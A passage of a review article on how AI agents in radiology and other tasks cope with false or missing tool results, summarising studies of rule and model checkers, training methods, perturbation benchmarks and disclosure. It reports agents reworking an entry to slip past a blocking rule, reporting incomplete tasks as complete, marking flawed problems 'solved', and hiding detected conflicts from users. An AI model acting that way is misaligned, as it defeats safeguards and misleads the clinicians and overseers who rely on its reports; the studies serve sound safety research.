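- a wrong side, level or size (6)
- information about another lesion or examination (6).

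Six agents attempted all 91 versions at three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The lowest level had only ordinary system checks, such as whether the agent had permission to write and whether an entry mixed up patients. The middle level added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited source exist, be current, and belong to the same patient and examination. The highest level added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each proposed entry with the documents available to the agent. It checked for excess certainty, wrong negation, wrong timing and unresolved contradictions, and for important omissions when the agent tried to finish. If a check blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice.

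High-severity errors occurred in 19.4% of episodes with ordinary checks, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with the rules and the model. The drop with the rules alone could be chance (95% confidence interval from 6.1 points fewer errors to 0.5 more). The 6.2-point drop with the rules and the model together is less likely to be chance (interval from 3.0 to 9.5 points fewer).

| Version | Ordinary checks | Fixed rules | Rules and model |
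|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading statement | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Misleading statement | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had errors in 7.3% of episodes with ordinary checks, while GLM-5.3 had errors in 14.6% with all the safeguards. Another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

The agents made 502 high-severity errors. The largest group, 30%, involved unsupported certainty or a wrong negation, such as "pulmonary embolism excluded" on the basis of an older scan. Another 26% involved reporting a task as complete when something essential was missing. The researchers rated other omissions as medium severity, so this group includes the most dangerous ones. A smaller group involved attributing a finding to the wrong patient, examination, side or lesion.

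Agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that ended in a high-severity error and in 83% of those that did not. They cited that document as the source for 58% of the false statements they wrote in these versions. Most agents therefore seem to have read the misleading statement and misjudged it. MiniMax M3 was an exception, since it had not opened the document before 28 of its 41 errors.

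A justified block did not always prevent the error. In one episode, an agent recorded a pulmonary embolism as "definitely absent" and described this as a final report, citing an outside scan from two days earlier. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then deleted the word "final" and saved the false exclusion. Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 still ended in a high-severity error.

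Most blocks were also unnecessary. With the rules and the model together, only 191 of 595 blocks across 546 episodes stopped an entry that would have violated the answer key. The other 404 amount to roughly a dozen for each episode spared a high-severity error. In a scenario where an outside letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side, the safeguards unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without saving the summary.

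Agents could usually recover from an unnecessary block, and overall task success did not fall. But the extra work raised the average time per episode from 25 to 30 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 348 to 481 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B, which ran on the hospital's own server. These figures exclude the checking model's time.

Replacing Gemma with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not reduce errors in the two agents where it was tried. The new checker blocked about half as many entries, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors looked well supported by the documents. In one scenario, a family doctor's letter said the patient had reported that an MRI done elsewhere was normal, but no MRI report was available. Four of six agents made a high-severity error with ordinary checks, and three still did with all the safeguards.

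### Checking a result against the image

If the original scan is available, software can check the tool's result before the agent reads it. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, do this in three steps. Tools write each result on a "card" with its supporting material, such as an outline drawn on the image. A checking model compares the cards with the image and with one another, and decides which to admit. A separate copy of the same model then answers from the image and the admitted cards. The checker never sees a tentative answer, so it cannot favour cards that agree with one.

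One test used 400 photographs of the back of the eye. Three tools each outlined the optic disc and the hollow at its centre, because a large hollow relative to the disc can be a sign of glaucoma. Giving the model all three results turned 178 correct answers into wrong ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, hardly changed, from 0.636 without tools to 0.627 with them, so the tools must also have corrected many wrong answers. With the checker, balanced accuracy rose to 0.730. When the same model called the tools, judged their results and answered in a single process, it scored 0.544.

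A filter can also help merely by giving the model less to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the checker with a random filter that admitted the same number of cards in each case. The random filter scored 0.637, which splits the gain into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.730-0.627}_{\text{total gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{0.637-0.627}_{\text{fewer cards}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.730-0.637}_{\text{better choice of cards}}$$

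Nearly all of the gain of 0.103 came from choosing better cards. On chest X-rays, where most of the tool results were useful, the total gain was only 0.016, because choosing better cards added 0.034 but seeing fewer of them subtracted 0.018. A hospital with reliable tools would therefore benefit much less from this kind of filter.

The checker still accepted about one in five wrong measurements of the eye, and it rejected 13% of the correct ones for eyes with glaucoma and 24% for eyes without. Without the image, it accepted 27% to 31% of the wrong measurements. The method needs no training, and it used about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text or image data) and 5.5 seconds per eye case, less than three systems in which several agents discuss each case. All of these systems used the same small model, so the comparison does not show how much a stronger model would need the checker.

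### Which altered findings a check can catch

All these checks depend on having something to compare. Fixed rules compare identifiers, dates and status labels. The Charité checker compares the agent's entry with the documents, while Zhang and colleagues compare the tool's result with the image. Applied to the kidney case, these comparisons would catch different errors:

| Error | Fixed rule | Agent's entry against the report | Report against the scan |
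|---|---|---|---|
| The report concerns another patient or body region | Yes, if the order and report both state the patient and region | No, if the entry repeats the report | Usually |
| The report names the left kidney instead of the right | Only if another record gives the side in a fixed field | No, because the entry matches the report | In principle |
| The report omits the kidney mass | Only if the template requires an entry for each organ | No | Only if the checker looks for unreported abnormalities |
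| The report adds "possible" to a definite mass | No | No, and it may block a correct firm statement | In principle |
| The agent changes "possible" to "definite" | Only if the report codes certainty | Yes | Sometimes |

The Charité checker can therefore correct an agent that overstates a report, but it can also enforce a mistake in the report. If a tester changes "right kidney" to "left kidney" throughout the only CT report, an agent that copies the error will pass, while one that writes "right" because the patient's pain is on that side may fail.

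Dropped findings are the hardest to catch. Even the checker with access to the image checks only the findings on the cards, so it has nothing to reject when a mass is left out. Another tool might report the mass, or the answering model might detect it in the image. When there is a text report but no image, the best safeguard may be a template that makes the omission visible.

More reliable tools would reduce the need for checks but would not remove it. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) uses tools that measure chest X-rays by fixed geometric rules and can draw the measurements on the image. Manual review supported the measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. The language model never sees the X-ray, and with Gemini-3-Flash its replies matched the tools' evidence 99.7% of the time. If that evidence were wrong, a model that followed it this closely would pass the error on. Lee and colleagues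 acknowledge this risk and say they have not established whether the agent can detect such errors. A doctor could at least check the measurements drawn on the image.

### Training the agent to judge its tools

The main alternative is to train the agent itself to recognize when a tool is likely to be wrong. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent, TEA-CXA, to answer chest X-ray questions using two other models, MedGemma and Lingshu, as tools. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards over repeated attempts. When the tools disagreed, the agent tried trusting one or the other. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned up to 0.2 more. Over many questions, the agent could learn which tool to trust for each kind.

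TEA-CXA answered 73.8% of 618 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, the better of its two tools. When the tools disagreed and one was right, it chose the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best untrained agent and 50% for chance. Training therefore helped, but the agent still followed the wrong tool in more than a third of these conflicts, and on the largest set of questions it chose the right one only 56.3% of the time.

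Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, go further by rewarding the agent for overruling most of its tools when they are wrong. Their agent has up to six chest X-ray tools and gives a probability *p* that a disease is present. The main reward is

$$1-(p-y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If the disease is present, an answer of 0.8 earns 0.96 and an answer of 0.2 earns 0.36. The agent gets another 0.1 if it is right when the majority of the tools it called is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when the majority is right. Training also uses cases of disagreement more often, because the agent learns little about whom to trust when every tool gives the same answer.

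Across six sets of X-rays, the agent's average accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 74.7% for the best single tool and 77.6% for a simple majority vote. The extra reward for overruling the majority seems to explain only a small part of this advantage. Removing that reward lowered average accuracy on three of the sets by 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 points for removing the emphasis on disagreements.

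*MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) describes a related method that trains an agent first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. In some of the examples, the agent reassesses a tool's output and revises its decision. This practice might help an agent question a single tool, which the other two methods do not directly teach.

Training takes more computation at the start than adding rules. Huai and colleagues used eight H800 processors and limited the agent to two tools because training time rises markedly with each added tool. Gan and colleagues used eight H200 processors for about 75 rounds, each with 256 questions and 16 attempts per question. This makes roughly 300,000 attempts, many with several tool calls. Using more tools also increases the computation needed for each diagnosis, although three tools gave almost the same accuracy as six. A hospital that replaced a tool would probably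 have to repeat some of the training, while a rule that compares patient numbers could stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues also object that training can only teach an agent to trust a tool in general, not to judge whether a particular result is right. The criticism is reasonable for TEA-CXA, which learns the strengths of each tool. It is less convincing against Gan and colleagues, whose agent sees the image and earns its extra reward for overruling the tools in a particular case. But both methods learn mainly from disagreements between tools. If the only CT report wrongly places the mass in the left kidney, the agent has no second opinion to choose instead, and if it has learned to trust radiology reports, it may be even more likely to accept the error.

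## Whether altered findings do more damage than noise in the prompt

Researchers often test language models by paraphrasing the prompt or adding typos or irrelevant details. If the results predicted how an agent handles a false CT report, hospitals would have little need to test it separately with altered findings.

In medical experiments, false content has done far more damage than awkward wording or extra detail, even when it was in the prompt. It is less clear whether a false statement does more damage in a tool return than in the prompt, because few studies have altered both.

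### What each disturbance changes

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to "work up bloood in urine, R flank pain" and mentions that the patient broke a wrist years ago. The typo and the old fracture are noise with no bearing on the diagnosis, so the agent makes an error if they change its answer. If the CT report is altered to put a kidney mass on the wrong side, however, the agent may be right to question the report, order an ultrasound or change its diagnosis, depending on what else it knows.

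Prompt noise is present from the start, and the agent can still collect correct evidence afterwards. An altered finding arrives partway through the agent's work, in answer to its own request and in the same format as every other result. The agent may then use it to choose the next test.

*DynamicDx* gives an example of false information changing which tests a model orders, although the researchers altered the patient's answers and left the test results correct. A 34-year-old man had a tremor from Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder. After the researchers changed 7 of his 18 answers, he seemed to have a sudden illness with weakness on one side. The model still placed 14 orders, but it replaced the nerve and muscle tests, which had been its only source of decisive evidence, with stroke imaging, a brain-wave recording and heart monitoring. Its diagnosis changed from the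 inherited disease to a functional movement disorder, which involves no structural damage to the nervous system.

Test results also seem to affect the model's final diagnosis more than the patient's history does. The researchers replayed the diagnosis step with evidence from a run in which the model had not seen the patient's video. Substituting that run's test results lowered accuracy by an average of 12.1 points, while substituting its history answers lowered it by only 0.3, partly because the records answered few of the questions. Falsified test results might therefore do more damage than falsified history answers, but the study did not falsify either.

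The place of a disturbance and its effect on the evidence are separate matters, as four versions of the kidney case show:

| | Evidence intact | Evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The request has typos and mentions an old wrist fracture | The request wrongly puts the pain on the left |
| In the tool return | The report calls the mass "worrisome for" cancer instead of "concerning for" cancer | The report puts the mass in the left kidney |

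Typos in the request and a false CT report differ in both where the error appears and whether it changes the findings, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. *Meissa* makes a cleaner comparison within tool returns, where random images harmed chest X-ray and pathology answers far more than rewording did.

### A benchmark that disturbs both requests and results

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested changes to both the user's request and the tool's output, though in everyday tasks such as finding a metro route. Seven models attempted 48 tasks and succeeded 97.9% of the time when nothing was changed. The researchers then changed one of four things: the names and descriptions of the tools, the user's request, the tool's output, or the conditions under which the tool ran, for example by adding a timeout. Each change came in light, medium and heavy versions. The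 table shows the seven models' average success rate.

| What changed | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| User's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Running conditions | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Tool's output | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

Even light changes to the tool's output did more damage than medium changes to the request. About 90% of the failures after a changed request came from choosing the wrong tool, while almost every failure after a changed output occurred when the model interpreted that output.

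The gap between altering requests and altering outputs is probably smaller than the averages suggest. Removing evidence from the output was the hardest change, with a success rate of 14.2% compared with 93.0% for renaming a tool, but it made some tasks impossible. A human annotator examined 60 tasks with evidence removed and could recover at least part of the answer from the output in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. The models also struggled when recovery was possible, since only 23 of the 48 light cases were solved by any of the seven models.

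The scoring makes the result harder to apply to dropped findings. A model succeeded only if it gave the original answer, so one that reported a missing value would apparently have failed, even though reporting the gap is the right response to an incomplete CT report. Each task also consisted of a single tool call, so the model could not run a second test to fill the gap.

Of the four kinds of changed output, false values and competing results are the closest to a body-part swap. Each kind has the same number of cases, so the average success rate for these two works out to about 61%. That is 16 points below the average for changed requests, half the gap in the table. Some of the changed requests were vague or contradicted themselves, so they were more than harmless noise.

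One result suggests that format matters as well as false content. When Zheng and colleagues renamed or rearranged the output fields but kept the evidence, the success rate was only 46.0%. Rewording had little effect in *Meissa*, which suggests that medical agents may cope better with ordinary prose, but a laboratory system that changes its data format could still cause errors.

Disturbances can also do more damage together than alone. Zheng and colleagues tested five combinations, with 16 tasks for each model at each level. At medium severity, the models succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% when they faced only the more damaging of the two changes. One of the worst combinations paired a contradictory request with an output that contained competing results. A clinical agent could easily face a similar combination if a hurried referral and a wrong report concern the same patient.

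### The most damaging change depends on the task

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no fixed ranking of which changes do the most damage. The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers work across software applications. In each run, they changed the user's request, the written procedure, the information carried over from an earlier conversation, or the description of a tool. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error.

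Scores fell by an average of 22% on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon, relative to the unaltered tasks. Among the five models with detailed results on both, changes to the procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. The size of the drop also varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its APEX-Agents score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although their scores on a general index of ability were almost the same.

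Irrelevant additions are the closest of these changes to prompt noise, and on APEX-Agents they did more damage than omissions or errors, so noise can do harm. But the instructions for these additions were to pad a request with at least 300 words of backstory, and few referrals contain that much irrelevant text.

The study offers less evidence on altered findings, because Xu and colleagues changed the tools' descriptions but not their results. The closest equivalent is an error in the carried-over information. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million, so the answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent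 could read. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

This resembles a dropped finding that the agent could have recovered from another document. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had solved unaltered. In 27 of these runs, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 runs its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

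Subtle changes can do more damage than obvious ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. Each group had only about 20 cases. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a tool with a false description keeps working and produces no error message, just as a CT report that names the wrong kidney comes with no warning.

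### False statements in medical prompts

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared harmless and misleading changes to medical questions in *GAPS*. They generated 92 questions about lung cancer and scored the answers from 0 to 1 against checklists based on clinical guidelines. They tested the changed questions on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. On questions about what to do for a particular patient, irrelevant details such as other illnesses lowered its score from 0.62 to 0.60, while a false premise lowered it to 0.33. Paraphrases and vague wording had a moderate effect, which was largest on the hardest questions.

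False premises that denied a correct part of the answer did more damage than those that endorsed an incorrect part. Only 17 of the questions concerned decisions about a particular patient, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between the effects of irrelevant details and false premises is large.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in conversations. Five models each questioned a simulated patient in 85 cases and then gave a diagnosis without any examination or laboratory results. Another model played the patient, with instructions to be vague, withhold facts or make things up. The table shows average accuracy for the most relevant behaviours.

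| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Vague | 79.5% | +0.7 points |
| Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 points |
| Withholds information | 68.9% | −9.9 points |
| Invents or misstates symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 points |

Fabrication lowered accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 points, and it was the only single behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Vague and incoherent answers caused no significant loss. Patients who fabricated still revealed most of the true facts. The share they revealed fell by only about 6 percentage points, so the false statements seem to have caused most of the loss of accuracy.

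The results support the expectation that a body-part swap would be worse than a dropped finding, but the patient behaviours tested only loosely match altered reports. A patient who withholds a symptom may reveal it under further questioning, whereas a stored report with a deleted finding will not change. Vague patients are an even weaker match for hedged reports, because they described their symptoms badly but did not suggest that the symptoms might be absent.

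False and missing information can also reinforce each other. One patient had benign positional vertigo, in which changing head position causes brief dizziness. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only misstated his symptoms or only withheld information. When he both exaggerated the length of the episode and hid what triggered it, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain. A CT report that moves one finding and omits another could mislead a model in the same way.

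Luo and colleagues conclude that an agent can recover withheld facts by asking better questions, but needs examinations, laboratory results or medical records to expose invented ones. Their conclusion assumes the test results are correct.

### How much a wrong measurement matters

The damage from a false result depends on the question. In *DeepTumorVQA*, the noise that lowered scores on measurement questions by 25 points had a smaller effect on questions that apply a medical rule, where accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.5%. The answer to a measurement question is the number itself, so an error in the number carries over to the answer. A medical rule often sorts numbers into broad categories. For example, the benchmark grades a spleen by its volume, with boundaries at 314.5, 500 and 800 cm³. An error that changes 450 cm³ to 495 cm³ would leave the grade the same.

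Accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.1% to 45.9%, on yes-or-no questions about whether an abnormality was present. Guessing would score about 50%, so the agent had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The small drop therefore does not show that agents can safely ignore errors when the question is simple.

Boundaries matter in the kidney case too. Changing the mass from 3.8 cm to 3.5 cm would probably make no difference, but changing it to 4.2 cm would cross the 4 cm boundary that doctors use in staging kidney cancer. The diagnosis would stay the same in both cases.

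### Tools can protect an agent from a false prompt

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent with tools resists false hints in the prompt. The agent writes chest CT reports. It starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a model that reads CT scans, then works through a checklist using ten tools that can outline organs, classify abnormalities or answer questions about the image.

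For 1,000 scans, the researchers added a false hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" when there was none. They then looked at the findings that each system had got right without the hint. The agent still got 83.7% of them right, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues credit the tool outputs and the agent's step-by-step record, which gave the agent evidence against the hint. That is plausible, but the agent also had a separate language model, a checklist and its own training, and the comparison with CT-Chat does not separate these effects.

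An agent that resists false hints because it trusts its tools may be more exposed when a tool is wrong. Suppose an agent is undecided about whether calcification is present, with odds of 1 to 1. It gives a tool result a likelihood ratio of 20 and a user's hint a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tool correctly reports no calcification and the user wrongly suggests it, the odds of calcification are

$$\frac{3}{20}=0.15, \qquad \text{a probability of about } 13\%.$$

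If the tool wrongly reports calcification and the user correctly doubts it, the odds are

$$\frac{20}{3}\approx 6.7, \qquad \text{a probability of about } 87\%.$$

Trusting the tool protects the agent in the first case but misleads it in the second. Trusting it less does not solve the problem, because with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the tool, the false hint would outweigh the tool's finding, and the probability of calcification would be 60%. The agent needs further evidence, such as a second reading of the scan, to find out which source is wrong.

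A high score on false hints is therefore not good evidence that an agent can handle a false CT report. Also, not every agent relies more on its tools than on the prompt. The models that Roy and colleagues tested abandoned more correct answers after a false statement attributed to a radiologist than after a false tool result.

### What a matched experiment would need

Comparisons within one study are the fairest, because the models, cases and scoring stay the same. Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues compare false content with harmless changes in this way, but only in questions and conversations. Zheng and colleagues changed both requests and tool outputs, but a light change to one may remove more information than a light change to the other. The 25-point loss from noisy measurements in *DeepTumorVQA* and the 0.02 loss from irrelevant details in *GAPS* are not evidence that tool returns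 are more dangerous, because the models, tasks and scoring differ, and only the model in *GAPS* still had everything it needed to answer correctly.

A matched experiment would run the same agent on the four versions of each case described earlier and on the unaltered case. The false statement should be the same whether it appears in the prompt or in the findings. For example, the referring doctor might remark that an earlier scan showed the mass in the left kidney, while the CT report correctly places it in the right. In the other version, the doctor's remark would be correct and the CT report would wrongly place the mass in the left kidney. An ultrasound that shows which kidney has the mass should be available in both versions and take the same number of turns.

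The doctor's remark normally comes before the report, so some runs should also reverse that order to control for timing. Clinicians should judge in advance how much each change ought to matter, to check that the harmless versions are harmless. The agent should keep its diagnosis after a harmless change, and it should get credit for questioning a false statement or ordering the ultrasound.

The extra damage from false content in a tool return is the error rate with the false report minus the error rate with a harmlessly reworded one. The same subtraction gives the extra damage in the prompt. The difference between the two is

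$$D=(E_{\text{tool, false}}-E_{\text{tool, reworded}})-(E_{\text{prompt, false}}-E_{\text{prompt, reworded}}).$$

If the error rates were 40% and 8% for the tool, and 25% and 10% for the prompt, *D* would be 32 − 15 = 17 points. A positive value would mean that the false statement does more damage in a tool return than in the prompt.

The experiment would need far more than the 20 questions in the audit by Roy and colleagues. Suppose the agent fails with the false report but not with the false prompt in 15% of cases, and the reverse in 5%. About 155 cases would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two conditions. Estimating *D* would take more cases.

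A doctor's remark can name the wrong side or express unwarranted doubt, just as a report can, but a deleted finding has no close equivalent in the prompt. A CT report that omits a kidney mass may give the agent a strong reason to think the kidneys are normal, while a doctor who doesn't mention the mass gives it little reason to think so.

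## Whether agents notice a wrong finding and say so

Suppose a CT report wrongly puts a mass in the left kidney. The agent doubts the report because the patient's pain is on the right, orders an ultrasound, finds the mass in the right kidney and writes the correct diagnosis. If it never mentions the conflict, the false CT report stays in the record, where a surgeon may later read it.

A test can therefore record separately whether the agent doubts a result, checks it, gives a correct final answer, and tells the user about the problem. Agents often do one of these without the others.

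### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

The broadest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave 14 models false results from three kinds of tool in non-medical tasks.

The models answered 418 factual questions using web search. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer (a former German chancellor instead of the current one), an unrelated answer ("11" as the chancellor) or an invented name. The models also asked a sub-agent, a second language model, to summarize documents. The researchers either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. Finally, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor. The researchers multiplied or divided each result by a factor of up to 2, or by a much larger factor, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

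| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate, plausible error | Override rate, plausible error | Adoption rate, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

The high adoption rate for web search is partly reasonable because many of the questions concern facts that change, and a model that learned last year's answer should usually prefer a newer source. But the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the false search results, several of them named Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit.

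Arithmetic is a clearer case because its answers cannot go out of date. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems alone, but adopted the executor's false output on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. The instructions told them to use the executor, so in some of these cases they may have been following instructions.

Models adopted false outputs less often when the errors were easy to check. They adopted 56.3% of the false outputs that kept the correct sign but only 14.7% of those that reversed it, and 57.1% of false logarithms but only 13.0% of false sums.

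When the agent could not see the source, it almost always followed the tool. In an extra test, a sub-agent reported on a long text that the main agent had not read, and seven models adopted the sub-agent's false claim in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was nearly as high, at 91.9%, but it is less informative here because the questions had four options, and guessing alone would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of them.

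Agents may resist mistakes that tools make by themselves more easily than mistakes written to be plausible. In *ToolGate* (2026), which tested agents that use tools to interpret images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). However, a model judged which outputs were wrong, and the tasks were different.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor, which suggests that they noticed something. The reasoning that some models write before answering is more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined this reasoning for six models, using only runs in which the model adopted the false result.

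In the arithmetic runs, Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases and the correct value in 73%, but never warned the user in its 355 runs. The larger Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and the correct value in 64%, and warned the user in 12 of 173 runs. The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

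These figures probably overstate how often the models detected the error. The "conflict" label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, and a model could mention the correct value without treating it as correct. Even so, the reasoning often gave readers cause to recheck the result, but only 4.2% of final answers included a warning across the search and arithmetic runs that adopted a false result. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of these warnings, and the figure falls to 1.5% without it.

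In the audit by Roy and colleagues, agents that gave up a correct answer almost never mentioned the conflict in their one-sentence reasons. The agents may still have noticed it, because a short reason written for the user can leave out a doubt that appears in the model's full reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the first arithmetic result arrived, using only runs in which the model accepted that result. The classifier separated correct results from false ones with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore contained information about the error even when that information had no effect on the answer.

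When the researchers shifted Qwen3-30B's internal activity slightly in the direction associated with false results, the model adopted false results 45% of the time, down from 58%. But the strongest shift reduced its accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%.

A model can also point out a flaw and still report success. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that were physically impossible because of one wrong value or assumption. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected version and marked the original as solved.

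In one problem, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam moving down when it should have lifted. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the reading and reported "solved". In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so software reading only the structured part of the answer would have missed it. The wrong value was in the question rather than a tool return, but a clinical agent could make the same mistake by entering "right kidney" in a diagnosis field and mentioning the contradictory CT report only in a long note.

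### Tool, user or background text

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, and as background text under the heading "Context". For search results, the adoption rates were 75.4%, 77.4% and 82.7%, respectively. For document summaries, they were 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4%. For arithmetic, the rate was 40.2% when the result came from the tool, but 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% as background text.

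The arithmetic gap may arise because a model with an executor can leave the calculation to it, while a model given only a number by the user may calculate the answer itself and find that the number is wrong. Yang and colleagues caution that the three conditions also differed in tool access and conversation structure.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite. Their models yielded more to a statement attributed to a radiologist than to one attributed to a tool. Pasting a false report into the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for returning it through a tool, because it could make an agent look safer or less safe than it is.

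### Telling the agent to check

Yang and colleagues tested whether instructions could help the same six models answer better when they doubted a result. The three instructions were to weigh the result against what the model already knew ("compare"), to seek independent evidence if the two conflicted ("verify"), and to report the competing claims and explain its choice ("disclose").

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct results | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy with correct results |
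|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

"Verify" offered the best balance, because "compare" also made models reject some correct results. But the models still adopted most of the false search results, and the benefit varied greatly. With the code executor, "verify" lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points and left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged.

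Reliability labels had less effect. When the researchers marked search results as "low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, the adoption rate was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "high" and 75.4% for no label. Without that instruction, labels had no statistically significant effect. A note such as "outside report, not verified" might therefore do little to protect a clinical agent, although the study did not test medical labels.

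Requiring agents to check their work may be more effective than leaving it up to them. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and made one tool result false. With no extra check, Haiku answered 72.4% correctly and Sonnet 81.5%. When the software made them reconsider before submitting, both reached 100%, and each wrongly doubted a correct result in one of 31 problems.

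When the models could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, they did so in only 7 of 54 runs, and accuracy stayed near 80%. The models checked their results in some way, including by redoing the calculation, in 37 runs, and they were right in all of them. They were right in 6 of the 17 runs without a check. This difference does not prove that checking caused the success, because the models may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see.

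The perfect score after compulsory reconsideration also overstates how well agents would do in a clinic. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. The error occurred only once, so the 11 of 55 runs that repeated the same call received the correct value, whereas a stored CT report would contain the same error each time it was read.

Advice about errors can even make agents perform worse. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file reports on a software platform while some of their tool calls failed. One message listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini, an old model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs with this message and 65.7% with a neutral reminder. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded only with the reminder, the agent given the advice had hit a temporary limit on requests and given up. In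 a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice turned success into failure in 17 of 215 pairs of runs and failure into success in none. An instruction to escalate doubtful findings could similarly make a clinical agent refer a question that one more test would have settled.

### Correct answers that hide the error

Agents recover much more often when the evidence after the false result is correct. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required several facts. The researchers changed one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue without altering any later outputs. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of alteration.

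The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of judged runs, it was right but did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in 32.7% it was right and did acknowledge this. Nearly two-thirds of the correct answers therefore came without any mention of the error. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence that read naturally.

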